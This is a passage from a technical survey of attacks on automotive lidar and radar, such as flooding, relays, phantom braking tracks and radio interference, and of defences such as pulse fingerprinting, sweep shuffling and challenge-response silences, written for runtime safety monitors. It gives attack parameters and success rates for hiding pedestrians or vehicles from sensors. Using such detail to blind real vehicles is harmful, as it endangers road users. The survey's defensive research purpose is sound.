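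At every speed, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of cases until the car was 20 m away. The software also missed the pedestrian in 24 per cent of cases at 60 to 70 m without an attack, so some of the misses at long range would have happened anyway. Between 20 and 40 m, where detection matters most, it missed the pedestrian only when the attack was running. The team's braking distance for 60 km/h is 20 m, excluding reaction time. If the obstacle reappeared at that distance, the car in the first section's example would still hit it at about 24 km/h.

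The attack did not weaken at higher speeds. An adapted form of flooding also hid the pedestrian from a lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting, though less reliably as the car came closer. Against an older lidar with a predictable schedule, a false wall contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 m from it.

In a separate experiment, a small vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar drove itself toward an inflatable car using Autoware, an open-source driving system. It stopped 7 m short without the attack, but crashed into the inflatable car when the lidar was flooded. In another run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

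The crash happened at no more than 5 km/h, to protect the test site, so no test combined high speed with automated driving. The road was straight and flat, and the team set the device to the lidar's known height, so it only had to turn sideways. The researchers argue that cars mostly drive fast on straight, flat roads anyway, and that following a slow car up and down is not difficult. Their argument is plausible, but on a busy street other vehicles block the laser. Companies such as Waymo may also have defences that outsiders cannot examine. The team warned five lidar suppliers and eight driving companies before publication, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

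### False points in a geometric check

A vehicle whose monitor uses lidar and a geometric algorithm to check for free road would stop for a false wall, as the Autoware vehicle did. Triggering such a monitor may take far fewer false points than fooling a neural network. Two points on a false upright surface can be enough for the detector in Perception Simplex. The monitor would brake even if the learned software correctly rejected the false wall.

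Removing points is more dangerous than adding them, and the effect depends on where the points are moved. If they fall below the lidar's minimum range, the beams come back empty. Under Bansal and colleagues' constraint on returning beams, a hidden lorry then looks like open road. If a synchronised attacker moves the points farther away, no beam is empty and the lorry seems to be at a safe distance.

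A geometric check might withstand flooding more easily, because an algorithm that reacted to every jump in slope would find obstacles everywhere and brake. If the false distances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 m, about one in five is shorter than 20 m, so a column of 64 beams contains roughly 13 points within 20 m of the car.

A car that braked for every stray point could not drive in rain or dust, so practical detectors usually ignore isolated points. The Autoware vehicle that crashed used such a detector, which grouped nearby points without a neural network. Flooding left too few neighbouring points on the inflatable car to form a group. That detector had no proven detection limit, and the team did not test the detector in Perception Simplex. Still, the crash shows that replacing a neural network with geometry is not enough if the points are wrong.

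According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), nobody can tell a single false point from a real one by looking at the point cloud. But together the scattered points form a large area of random distances, which rarely occurs in normal driving, and both groups led by Sato suggest looking for such areas. A monitor that found one could treat it as a missing reading and slow the vehicle.

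### Treating missing echoes as obstacles

A monitor can guard against deleted points by treating a direction as occupied, rather than clear, when a beam that should have reached the road returns nothing. An attacker who deletes points can then cause a needless stop but cannot make the road appear open.

Cao and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. Their check sorts all points in a scan by horizontal direction and raises an alarm if it finds a gap wider than one degree. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and correctly classified all 611 attack scans and all 75 normal scans that the team recorded with a real lidar. It raised no alarm on 99.98 per cent of about 7,480 normal scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car in and around Karlsruhe.

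This is a very good result for a check that takes 8 milliseconds, but a monitor runs the check many times. At ten scans per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per cent means about one false alarm every eight minutes, if alarms are independent. The estimate is rough because it rests on one or two scenes. A monitor could brake only after finding a gap in several successive scans, which would delay braking slightly.

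The check also accepts a direction if any beam returns from it, so an attacker could remove the points on an obstacle and still pass the check by leaving one point on the road below. A stricter rule has to examine each beam separately, which requires knowing which beams should return.

The first limit is that the rule can apply only to beams that normally hit something within range. The VLP-16 has 16 beams, spaced two degrees apart from 15 degrees below the horizontal to 15 degrees above. The eight that point upwards normally hit nothing on an open road. If the sensor is 1.8 m above flat ground, the beam one degree below the horizontal would reach the road after 103 m, beyond the lidar's range of 100 m. The highest of the remaining seven beams reaches the road 34 m ahead, which is enough for a car that needs 23 m to stop.

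The rule would still miss some obstacles. If the side of a semi-trailer is 15 m ahead, with its underside 1.2 m above the road, the beam three degrees below the horizontal passes beneath it and returns from the road as usual. Only the higher beams hit the trailer, and the rule ignores their missing returns, so an attacker could hide the trailer by removing just the points from those beams. The rule also causes needless stops at the top of a hill, where the road drops away and beams that normally hit it pass above it.

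Glass lets most of a pulse through or reflects it like a mirror, so a shop window can leave a gap in the scan and cause a false alarm. A monitor can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only the road the car is about to use. Water is harder to exclude because a puddle in the lane reflects the pulse forwards, away from the lidar. A car with a strict rule about gaps might brake for every large puddle.

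Fresh asphalt returns little light, especially where the beam meets it at a shallow angle, so some beams may come back empty well before 34 m and the rule could cause needless stops. But a glossy black car can also return too little light for the lidar to detect, and without the rule the monitor would treat it as open road instead of stopping. The rule would also catch some of the hostile surfaces that Bansal and colleagues had to exclude from their constraint. The KITTI result cannot show whether these benefits outweigh the needless stops, because the recordings come from daytime drives in good weather and the simpler check needs only one return in each direction.

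The rule would disrupt driving less if the monitor responded gradually, limiting the car's speed so that it could always stop within the stretch of road from which echoes have returned. With the brakes and reaction time of the earlier example, 10 m of confirmed road would still allow about 38 km/h. An occasional gap farther ahead would slow the car a little, while a lasting gap close to the car would bring it to a stop.

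A synchronised attacker could defeat even the strict rule by faking the echo each beam would get from an empty road. No echo would be missing and the distances would agree with one another, like the consistent satellite ranges that pass the residual test. Random firing times are a good defence because they would cause errors of a metre or more in the faked distances, making the false road visibly rough.

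### Interference with the circuits and with the map

An attacker can also interfere with a lidar using radio waves, which an optical filter does not stop. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directed radio waves at five commercial lidars, whose internal wiring acted as an antenna. Depending on the signal, the waves shifted measured distances by up to 10 cm, removed points, added false ones or made the lidar switch itself off. The team hid an object from 5 m away and added more than 16,000 false points on a VLP-16, at least twice as many as Sato and colleagues achieved with a laser.

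Lidars monitor their own temperature, voltage and motor, partly because a laser that stopped turning could injure someone's eyes. Jin and colleagues disturbed the part that tracks the motor, and the lidar's protection, working as designed, shut the sensor down needlessly. It stayed off after the attack ended, until someone restarted it by hand. A vehicle's monitor should notice a lidar that sends no data, but the fallback may then have to work without a lidar for the rest of the trip.

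Lidar can also provide a position, which makes it a possible backup for satellite navigation. The software compares the current scan with a map or earlier scans and finds the position where they match best. False points can make it find the wrong position. SLAMSpoof, a laser attack from 2025, caused errors of 4.2 m or more, which is wider than a traffic lane. It worked best where the surroundings had few distinctive shapes. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) set out to overcome this limit in *D-SLAMSpoof*.

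*MirrorDrift* (2026) describes a way to cause such errors without sending any signal. A mirror that swings back and forth deflects the lidar's pulses, so reflected objects appear as moving points behind the glass. On a recent car lidar with protection against interference, the position error reached 6.03 m. The echoes are the lidar's own light, so they would pass a test of whether the pulses are genuine.

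## Radar interference and false radar echoes

Like lidar, radar detects obstacles by the reflection of its own signal, but it keeps working in fog too thick for lidar. Cars use it for automatic emergency braking, a simple runtime monitor that tracks the distance to whatever is ahead and brakes if the driver or the driving software does not. All these radars share one frequency band, so a car's radar picks up signals from other cars' radars even when nobody is trying to spoof it.

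### Distance and speed from a rising tone

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars. Instead of a short pulse, they transmit a tone whose frequency rises steadily for some tens of microseconds and then starts again. By the time an echo of this sweep comes back, the tone has risen further. The radar mixes the echo with the tone it is transmitting at that moment and measures the difference in frequency,

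*f* = 2*dS*/*c*,

where *d* is the distance, *S* the rate at which the tone rises and *c* the speed of light. If the tone rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, an object at 60 m returns an echo after 400 ns and produces a difference of 8 MHz. An echo that arrives 100 ns later raises the difference by 2 MHz, and the radar reports the object 15 m farther away.

Several objects produce several difference frequencies at once, and the radar separates them mathematically. So a false echo doesn't automatically replace a real one, though it can in a lidar that keeps only the strongest return.

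The distance hardly changes between one sweep and the next, so the radar gets the speed from the phase of the difference signal, which is its position within a wave cycle. At 77 GHz, the wavelength is 3.9 mm. An object approaching at 10 m/s moves 0.2 mm in 20 microseconds, which shortens the round trip by 0.4 mm, or about a tenth of a wavelength. The phase shifts by 37 degrees, and the radar computes the speed as

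*v* = *λ*Δ*φ*/(4*πT*),

where *λ* is the wavelength, Δ*φ* the phase shift in radians and *T* the time between sweeps. It combines hundreds of sweeps into one frame and compares the phase between its antennas to find the direction.

The radar sorts the signal into cells, one for each combination of distance and speed, and registers an object where the signal exceeds a threshold. Many radars compute this threshold from the average signal in neighbouring cells, so it rises and falls with the noise.

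### How foreign signals get in

An echo weakens with the square of distance on the way out and again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A foreign transmitter's signal travels only one way and falls with the square. The power equations in Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, imply that a second radar of the same type at distance *d* arrives

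4*πd*²/*σ*

times as strong as the echo from an object at that distance. Here *σ* is the object's radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly it reflects. For a cross-section of 10 m² and a distance of 50 m, the ratio is about 3,100. With a clear line of sight, a foreign radar 2.8 km away would be as strong as that echo.

A narrow filter gives the radar some protection by passing only difference frequencies up to 10 or 20 MHz, so a foreign signal matters only while its frequency is that close to the radar's own. If the foreign signal's frequency rises at a different rate, it crosses this range in a few microseconds and leaves a burst that raises the noise. If it rises at the same rate, the difference stays constant, as it would for an echo, and the radar may report a ghost object.

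Researchers disagree about how often such ghosts will occur by accident. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, consider lasting ghosts unlikely in modern radars with fast sweeps. In the example above, the other radar would have to start sweep after sweep within about a microsecond of the right moment. Bazzi and colleagues expect similar radars to disturb one another often because manufacturers use only a limited number of configurations. But their simulations give every vehicle identical radar settings, which makes interference more likely than in traffic with a mix of radars.

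### Interference as cars carry more radars

Recent measurements show that interference mainly reduces a radar's range. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, 2026), a General Motors study, exposed three radars to as many as 30 others. In a shielded chamber, 5, 15 and 30 interfering radars raised one radar's noise by 2.5, 5 and 8 dB respectively. The 8 dB rise is a sixfold increase in noise, but because of the fourth-power law it should cut the range by only about 37 per cent.

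Outdoors, another radar did much worse. Its maximum detection range fell from 200 m to 80 m, and a target at 180 m became undetectable once 12 interfering radars were on. The last ten radars the team switched on transmitted sweeps similar to the test radar's and caused an especially large drop in the signal-to-noise ratio of a reflector 60 m away. The team placed weak radars nearby to simulate stronger ones farther away, so the test reproduced the strength of the interference but not the movement of traffic.

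The type of threshold determined how the radars failed. A radar with a fixed threshold reported many false objects, which would make an emergency-braking monitor brake needlessly. One with an adaptive threshold reported no false objects but lost weak targets, so the monitor might miss an obstacle. People reflect radar signals much more weakly than cars do. Because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a radar that can just detect one object at 80 m would detect another that reflects a hundredth as strongly only to about 25 m.

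Longman and colleagues regard today's interference as manageable because relatively few vehicles have radar, but expect this to change as new cars carry more radars. They simulated a six-lane highway with one, three or seven radars per equipped car. The probability of detecting a target stayed above 95 per cent in light traffic but fell below 20 per cent in the worst cases. Medium traffic was worse than heavy traffic, where vehicles shield one another from most of the signals. Bazzi and colleagues found the same pattern for forward-facing radars.

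The most effective remedy in the General Motors simulations assigns each radar its own slots in time and frequency. This requires the radars to share a clock, which the paper suggests taking from satellite navigation. Someone who jammed satellite signals could then degrade the radars too, unless the cars had a good backup clock.

### A phantom car that brakes realistically

Deliberate jamming has much the same effects as accidental interference, except that the attacker chooses when and where they occur. To add a convincing false object, a spoofer has to match what the radar measures, including the object's speed.

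Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, used roadside transmitters to deceive a test vehicle's radar, whose settings they knew. They made a false object appear to move by changing its distance over time. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, point out that a radar also measures speed separately, from the phase, so simply comparing that speed with the change in distance would expose the attack.

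Komissarov and Wool removed this contradiction. In their scenario, the attacker drives ahead of the victim and sends back imitations of its radar sweeps. The delay sets the false distance, and the phase change between sweeps sets the false speed. The attacker can control the two independently and so make them agree. The team made a car 60 m ahead appear to brake at 10 m/s², about as hard as a real car can, and reach the victim after about 3.5 seconds. The table gives the intended track and what the radar would measure if the attacker changed only the distance.

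| Time | Reported distance | Closing speed, if the attacker fakes both | Closing speed, if the attacker fakes only distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 1 s | 55 m | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 2 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 3 s | 15 m | 30 m/s | 0 m/s |

Between the first and second seconds, the reported distance shrinks by 15 m. That fits a speed rising from 10 to 20 m/s, but not a speed of zero.

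This was an emulation in which two programmable radios, connected by cables, served as the attacker and the victim at about 1 GHz instead of 77 GHz. The attacker knew the victim's settings, and the real distance and speed never changed. In a second test, the car ahead seemed to accelerate away while it actually stayed 60 m in front. On a road, the radar might still detect the real car as a separate object, but the cables carried no echo from a real car.

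### Tests over the air

Three later groups sent false signals through the air: Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*; Vennam, Jain and colleagues, in *mmSpoof*; and Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*.

| Test | Frequency | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz | Two stationary radars 4 m apart | Several phantoms, moving at about 0.016 m/s |
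| Vennam and colleagues | 24 GHz | Commercial radar on a moving car, at distances beyond 100 m | About 30 m and 2 m/s added to the true values |
| Hunt and colleagues | 1.5 GHz | Purpose-built radar, with attacker and victim in moving cars | A car driving away appeared to approach |

None of these tests combined a current 77 GHz car radar, normal road speeds and a phantom that brakes hard. Ordean and Garcia came closest in hardware, with radars that the industry uses as a reference for testing driver assistance, and their attack needed no link between attacker and victim. But their phantoms moved too slowly to create an emergency and would have taken more than four minutes to cover the 4 m between the two radars.

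Vennam and colleagues' test came closest to real driving. Their device receives the victim's signal, shifts its frequency slightly and sends it back. Because the tone is always rising, the radar can't distinguish a frequency shift from a change in delay. In the earlier example, a shift of 2 MHz moves the object 15 m towards or away from the radar. The phantom can therefore appear closer to the radar than the device is, which was impossible for the first lidar relay. The device has to estimate some of the radar's settings, but it doesn't have to predict when a sweep begins. On the moving car, the median error was 1.8 per cent in distance and 2.7 per cent in speed.

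Hunt and colleagues hid a real object by raising the background around it until the radar's adaptive threshold was higher than the object's echo. In a road test, a car driving away at 9 m/s disappeared from the victim radar's data at 50 m, as soon as the attack began. By adding a phantom at the same time, the team could make the car appear to be somewhere else. The attacker's equipment determined the radar's settings from a few frames of its signal.

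Objects close to the radar are harder to hide because, by the fourth-power law, their echoes are much stronger. When Hunt and colleagues simulated full-scale car radars with the attacker 75 m away, the attack hid most objects beyond about 25 m but few nearer ones. At about 25 m, an object's echo was as strong as the attacker's signal. If the attacker halved the distance to the victim, the false signal would be four times as strong, and the attack would hide most objects beyond about 18 m. A more powerful transmitter would also reduce this distance.

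Direction is harder to fake than distance or speed. The attack by Vennam and colleagues cannot change it, so their phantom always lies on the line from the radar to the device. Xiao, Zhou and Yan created false objects at chosen angles in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (2025), with average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees, but only in a simulator. At 50 m, an error of 2.67 degrees moves the object 2.3 m sideways, enough to put it in the wrong lane. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, lists further practical limits, including that false signals weaken with distance and that an attacker must send them continuously to move an object.

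### Why one radar can't expose a consistent track

A radar could check whether a reported object is plausible by comparing the object's change in distance with its reported speed. This check would have caught the method of Sun and colleagues, but not a false track like Komissarov and Wool's, in which the two agree, just as a consistent set of false satellite ranges leaves no residuals. A limit on acceleration would not catch that track either, because the phantom brakes no harder than a real car.

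A radar can also check whether an echo's strength fits its distance. As a car approaches from 60 m to 15 m, its echo should become 256 times stronger. Vennam and colleagues matched their signal's strength to the false distance when they made a car at 35 m appear to be at 25, 15 and 5 m. A radar cannot apply this test very strictly, because the strength of a real echo also changes with the car's angle and with reflections from the road. Komissarov and Wool suggest looking for a few weak sweeps at the start of each frame, before their attacker has synchronised, but they acknowledge that weather and fading can produce the same pattern.

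Checking an echo's direction works best against an attacker far to the side of the road. It fails if the attacker drives directly ahead, where a real braking car would be, and it can also fail if the attacker is in the next lane. The line from the radar to a device 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side is only 0.7 m from the car's path at a distance of 10 m, so a phantom approaching along this line looks like a car cutting in.

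These checks all depend on the same received wave, from which the radar derives distance, speed, strength and direction. They make attacks harder and expose careless ones, but they cannot confirm that the wave is an echo. The radar can confirm this only by putting something unpredictable into its sweeps or comparing its result with another sensor's.

### The effect on emergency braking

A monitor cannot rely on having time to recognise a false track before it must act. Suppose a car is following another at 120 km/h with a gap of 60 m, and a false track shows the car ahead braking at 10 m/s². The false car would stop about 116 m ahead of where the following car was when the braking appeared to begin. With the brakes and reaction time of the first section's example, the following car needs 86 m to stop, so its monitor must act within 0.9 seconds of that moment. By then, the false car still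 appears to be 56 m away and only 9 m/s slower. A radar that produces 25 frames per second will have recorded about 22 frames, all consistent with a real emergency.

The monitor then brakes hard on a fast road for no reason. Fitting more sensors may not prevent this. Ordean and Garcia note that safety requirements currently favour acting when any one sensor detects danger, so a single deceived radar is enough to trigger braking. In fog or heavy rain, the radar may also be the only sensor with a usable reading.

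Making the monitor miss a real obstacle is harder. A phantom farther away does not help if the monitor still detects the real object and brakes for the nearest one, so the attacker has to hide the real echo too. That takes more power the closer the object is, but a fast car has to detect obstacles while they are still far away. If the radar detects objects only within 25 m, the example car can stop in time only from about 62 km/h or less.

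The monitor could measure the noise and reduce the car's speed to match the remaining range, as Perception Simplex does in fog. This would work against interference that raises the noise everywhere. The attack by Hunt and colleagues can raise the background only around a chosen distance and speed, so an average over the whole scan may look normal. To detect this, the monitor would have to calculate the detection range separately for each part of the scan, and it might then slow the car needlessly for ordinary clutter such as a guardrail.

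## How lidar and radar can recognise their own echoes

Lidar and radar, unlike satellite receivers, transmit the signal whose echo they measure. They can therefore add something unpredictable to each transmission, such as a random delay or frequency jump, and accept only echoes that match it. An echo from 150 m away returns within a microsecond, and the sensor can check it immediately, whereas a Galileo receiver has to wait for a key.

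A defence of this kind can reject false echoes, reveal that an attack is happening, or recover the true distance, but doing one doesn't guarantee the others. A lidar that rejects every false pulse may still have lost the real echo, which leaves the monitor without a reading. Detecting the attack lets the monitor slow the vehicle down, but continuing at normal speed requires the true distance.

### Random timing and coded pulse pairs

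As the tests of newer lidars showed, firing each pulse at a slightly random time stops an attacker from choosing where false points appear. It does much less against flooding, because the lidar still accepts the false pulses. Nagata and colleagues recommend lidars with this random timing against their own attack on lidar positioning, which requires the attacker to know the scan pattern.

Pulse fingerprinting lets the lidar reject false pulses. The lidar sends two pulses separated by a random interval, perhaps 300 ns for one measurement and 480 ns for the next, and accepts only a pair with the right interval. Manufacturers have not published how their versions work, but Sato and colleagues believe they use this method. The receiver must tolerate small timing errors, so two unrelated pulses can match by chance. In 2025, Sato and colleagues defeated the interval codes in commercial lidars, removing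 at least 96 per cent of the points in the attacked area.

An illustrative calculation shows why a code that stops stray pulses can fail against a flood of them. Suppose that a random pair of pulses matches the interval with probability *p*. If *n* independent pairs arrive during one measurement, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one false match among 50 random pairs is 64 per cent. If the lidar also checks a second, independent property, which a random pair matches 10 per cent of the time, the probability that a random pair passes both checks is 0.2 per cent. The chance of a false match among 50 pairs then falls to about 10 per cent.

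| Random pairs per measurement | False match, interval only | False match, interval and second property |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 500 | over 99% | 63% |

If every false match replaced a real echo and the attacker produced 50 pairs per measurement, the interval code alone would preserve about 730 of the roughly 2,000 points on a car close ahead, and both checks together would preserve about 1,810. An attacker who could produce ten times as many pairs would cancel out the improvement from the second check.

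### A chip that also checks pulse strength

In October 2026, Risa Nonaka and co-workers at Keio University presented a lidar chip designed for two such checks, in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. The lidar varies both the interval between the two pulses and the ratio of their strengths, which might be 5:3 for one pair and 4:5 for the next. It accepts a pair only if

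|Δ*t* − Δ*t*₀| ≤ *τ* and |*r* − *r*₀| ≤ *ε*,

where Δ*t* and *r* are the measured interval and ratio, Δ*t*₀ and *r*₀ are the values it sent, and *τ* and *ε* are the permitted errors. The ratio survives the trip because both pulses take the same path to the same surface and weaken by the same factor. This holds only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light, so a very bright false pulse might still spoil the measurement.

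The team flooded a prototype with false pulses while it scanned a pedestrian 40 m away. Without the fingerprint, every measurement failed and the pedestrian disappeared from the scan. With it, 73 per cent of measurements were correct and the pedestrian was visible again.

However, the chip did not check echoes during the attack. The team scanned the scene twice, at a different laser strength each time, and checked the recorded data afterwards. The lidar has yet to send and check a complete pair in one measurement. The test was also indoors and covered only one kind of flooding. Nonaka and colleagues say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defences.

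The proof behind Perception Simplex requires an echo from every beam that hits an obstacle, so it no longer applies when 27 per cent of measurements still fail. A statistical argument might replace it. If beams failed independently, two neighbouring beams in a column would both return correctly 53 per cent of the time, and the monitor would miss an obstacle ten columns wide, with two beams in each, in about one scan in 2,000. But a single attacking laser affects neighbouring beams together, so the real miss rate could be much higher. A monitor that treats missing echoes as obstacles would avoid this danger, but with so many echoes missing it would probably stop the car.

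### Why lidars use such short codes

A third pulse would add a second random interval, which in the illustrative example would cut the chance that a random group of pulses matches from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. Sato and colleagues argue that eye safety rules this out, since twice as many pulses would double the laser's average power. They therefore regard simple codes as unavoidable.

Manufacturers could instead divide the same energy among more pulses, but this would shorten the lidar's range. The strength of an echo from a large surface falls with the square of distance, so a lidar that can detect a full-strength pulse from a surface at most 100 m away could detect a half-strength pulse from at most 71 m and a quarter-strength pulse from at most 50 m. With the brakes and reaction time of the first section's example, halving the range to 50 m would lower the highest safe speed from about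 130 to 90 km/h.

Eye safety therefore allows longer codes, but at a shorter range. A delivery robot or a slow shuttle could accept this more easily than a car on a motorway. A receiver could also recover some of the range by adding the pulses together. Varying the strength ratio between two pulses avoids the need for a third, but the lidar still has to detect the weaker one.

### Shuffling a radar sweep

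A radar sweep has a starting frequency, a rate of rise, a duration and a phase, and the radar could vary any of them. Ordean and Garcia consider only the starting frequency practical to vary, because the sweep's frequency range and duration determine how finely and how often the radar measures. They argue that varying the phase would do little against their attack. Bazzi and colleagues point out that changing the starting frequency has no effect if each sweep fills the whole available band.

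*BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) avoids this problem by cutting each radar sweep into 32 parts and transmitting them in random order. For a real echo, the difference frequency depends only on the travel time and on how fast the tone rises, so it is the same in every part. A false signal that follows the usual order is at the wrong frequency most of the time, so its difference frequency jumps from part to part.

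Each part covers only 1/32 of the band, so on its own its distance resolution would be 32 times coarser. The radar uses the order in which it sent the parts to put the received ones back in sequence. The phase is then continuous from one part to the next, which restores the full resolution.

In simulations with one to ten false signals, the real object's signal was typically about 80 times as strong as the strongest false one, compared with 1.6 times for an ordinary radar. But when Moon and colleagues chose a poor width for the parts, the false energy collected at two frequencies, and the typical advantage shrank by a factor of five.

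The energy from the false signal spreads out and raises the noise. Moon and colleagues consider this less serious than a ghost object, which is reasonable when the aim is to avoid needless braking. For a monitor that must not miss a pedestrian, the noise is more serious because it can hide a weak echo. The simulation probably overstates the added noise, since it assumes that the radar's filter lets through signals at the wrong frequency. Each part spans about 159 MHz, so a good filter would block the false signal except when a shuffled part happens to be in its usual place, which is the case for an average of one part in 32.

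Sun and colleagues also proposed a random starting frequency or phase, but they used a trained classifier to decide whether the response was genuine. The monitor's check therefore depends on a learned component again. According to Ordean and Garcia, the evidence for random starting frequencies as of 2022 came only from numerical simulations. They still urged manufacturers to adopt the method quickly, because it would make their own attack impossible if it worked in hardware.

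Shuffling does less against the device of Vennam and colleagues, which returns the radar's own sweep, including every random jump, with a small shift in frequency. They suggest changing the radar's settings with every sweep. Changing how fast the tone rises would help, because a given shift then produces a different distance each time. A shift of 2 MHz moves an object by 15 m if the tone rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, but by 12 m if it rises by 25 MHz per microsecond. A real object stays at the same distance in both sweeps. Ordean and Garcia would leave the rate fixed to protect the quality of the measurement, so a designer would have to find out how much variation the radar can tolerate.

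### Falling silent to expose an attacker

A sensor can also detect an attack by briefly not transmitting. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a version called PyCRA, in which the sensor switches its transmitter off at a random moment. Obstacles then have no signal to reflect, so anything the sensor still receives must come from another source. An attacker can stop transmitting too, but only after detecting the pause, and electronics always take some time to react.

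The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade after it stops transmitting, which could mask an attack. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading signal and raises an alarm if the measurements differ too much from the prediction. In one example, the attacker's signal disappeared within 2 milliseconds while the sensor's own took 35, but PyCRA still detected the attack. PyCRA can also transmit a weaker signal before going silent, which makes the silence harder to notice.

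Shoukry and colleagues expect the method to suit radar, but they tested it on the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed in cars and on radio-tag readers. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) soon showed that a fast attacker can bypass it. A digital system reads its sensor only at intervals, so an attacker who reacts quickly enough can stop before the next reading. Using a few cheap parts, the team did this to a medical device that counts the drops in an infusion. They concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time. A device that only returns what it receives doesn't need to react, because it stops transmitting whenever the radar does.

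Silence also interrupts the radar's measurements. Kapoor (2017), in *A Spatio-Temporal Approach to Mitigate Automotive Radar Spoofing Attacks*, warns that long or frequent gaps could make a vehicle lose control. A car at 60 km/h travels less than 2 cm in a millisecond, so an occasional short silence matters little. The gaps matter more if the radar also uses them to estimate the attacker's signal and correct for it. Kapoor tested an earlier method of this kind and found that its corrections faded during a long attack, because between silences the method came to treat the false reading as correct.

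Kapoor's alternative uses several radar beams with different directions and frequencies. They take turns switching off at random, so the others can continue measuring. If the radar receives a signal on the frequency of a beam that is off, it discards the affected beams and computes the distance from the rest. In Kapoor's simulations of one car following another, the distance estimates were six times as accurate as those from the earlier methods. *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar* (Kapoor, Vora and Kang, 2018) also reported better detection and accuracy than three other methods, again in simulation. The method can recover the distance only if some beams escape the attack, so it would fail if an attacker covered all the frequencies.

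### Recovering the distance from the raw signal

When an attacker floods a lidar with light, the real echo usually still reaches the receiver. The lidar records the light's strength over time as a waveform, then keeps only the strongest peak. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) kept the complete waveform and tried to find the real echo in it.

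One defence uses the fact that many modern lidars measure in several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so it produces the same pattern of pulses in every receiver, whereas real echoes arrive at different times because the lidar's own beams hit objects at different distances. The obvious approach, averaging the waveforms and subtracting the shared pattern from each, recovered at most 45 per cent of the points in tests on simulated attacks and left many false ones.

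The team therefore trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of the waveform as background, a real echo or an attack pulse. The software removes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak. When the network could compare at least four directions, it recovered 83 to 90 per cent of the points to within half a metre. With one direction, it recovered about 70 per cent, but standard object detectors then found few objects, and almost none on one of the two datasets. Recovering most points correctly is therefore not enough if the wrong ones hide an object's shape.

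Yoshida and colleagues also tested the network on a near-production lidar under a real attack. Although they had trained it only on simulated attacks, it restored 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 per cent while driving at up to about 30 km/h. The vehicles were between 3 and 59 m away. Without the network, the detectors found almost nothing. The team acknowledges that the network may create ghost objects, but did not analyse how often it does so during driving.

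Yoshida and colleagues would switch the network on only after a separate system has detected an attack. They cite the detector in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), which succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time at cruising speed. Even with the network on, they expect the car to slow down or head for a safe place, using the reconstructed data to help it get there.

A runtime monitor should not use this reconstruction to decide that a road is clear. The monitor's guarantee needs a limit on the error in each distance, and the network provides only a success rate. The 10 to 17 per cent of points that were off by more than half a metre could be off by any amount. The certification standards that keep learned perception out of the safety layer would also rule out this network.

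Using the reconstruction is easier to defend if the monitor slows the car as soon as it detects flooding and lets the reconstruction add obstacles but never remove them. A ghost obstacle would cause a needless stop, but a missed object would make the monitor no less safe than it would be without the reconstruction. The learned driving software could use the reconstructed scene more freely to choose where to pull over, as long as the monitor's speed limit did not depend on that scene.

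### Coherent lidar and the problem of relays

Coherent lidar works like FMCW radar, mixing the returning light with the continuous beam it is emitting. Light from an ordinary laser is almost always too far from the lidar's frequency to produce a usable signal. Light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres has a frequency of about 193 million MHz, so if the receiver accepts differences of up to 1,000 MHz, another laser has to match the lidar's frequency to within about one part in 190,000.

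A coherent lidar also spreads its light over a much longer time than a short pulse lasts, so designers could vary the signal without adding strong pulses. This makes it attractive where eye safety limits a pulse code. Nonaka and colleagues consider it inherently somewhat robust but too complex and expensive for most cars. An attacker who returned the lidar's own light after a delay would still pass the frequency test, just as a relay can fool a radar.

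A relay can return even an unpredictable code without knowing it, but it cannot make a false point appear closer than the relay itself. The dangerous case is a relay beside a stopped lorry that returns a stronger copy slightly after the real echo. A lidar that keeps the strongest match would then report the lorry too far away. Keeping the first match instead would give the correct distance, unless the attacker also drowned out the real echo.

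In rain or dust, a sensor that keeps the first echo with the right code may detect a drop or dust particle instead of the obstacle behind it. This method also doesn't protect against a tilted mirror in the road, because the first matching echo comes from whatever the mirror reflects.

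## Copied, moved and altered fiducial markers

A fiducial marker is a printed pattern of known size and code from which a camera computes its own position and orientation. The computation uses fixed rules and geometry rather than a neural network. Li (2025), in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, calls it completely explainable, which makes markers attractive as an input for a runtime monitor. However, a printed marker looks the same to every camera, whereas a lidar can vary its pulses to recognise them later.

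### From four corners to a position

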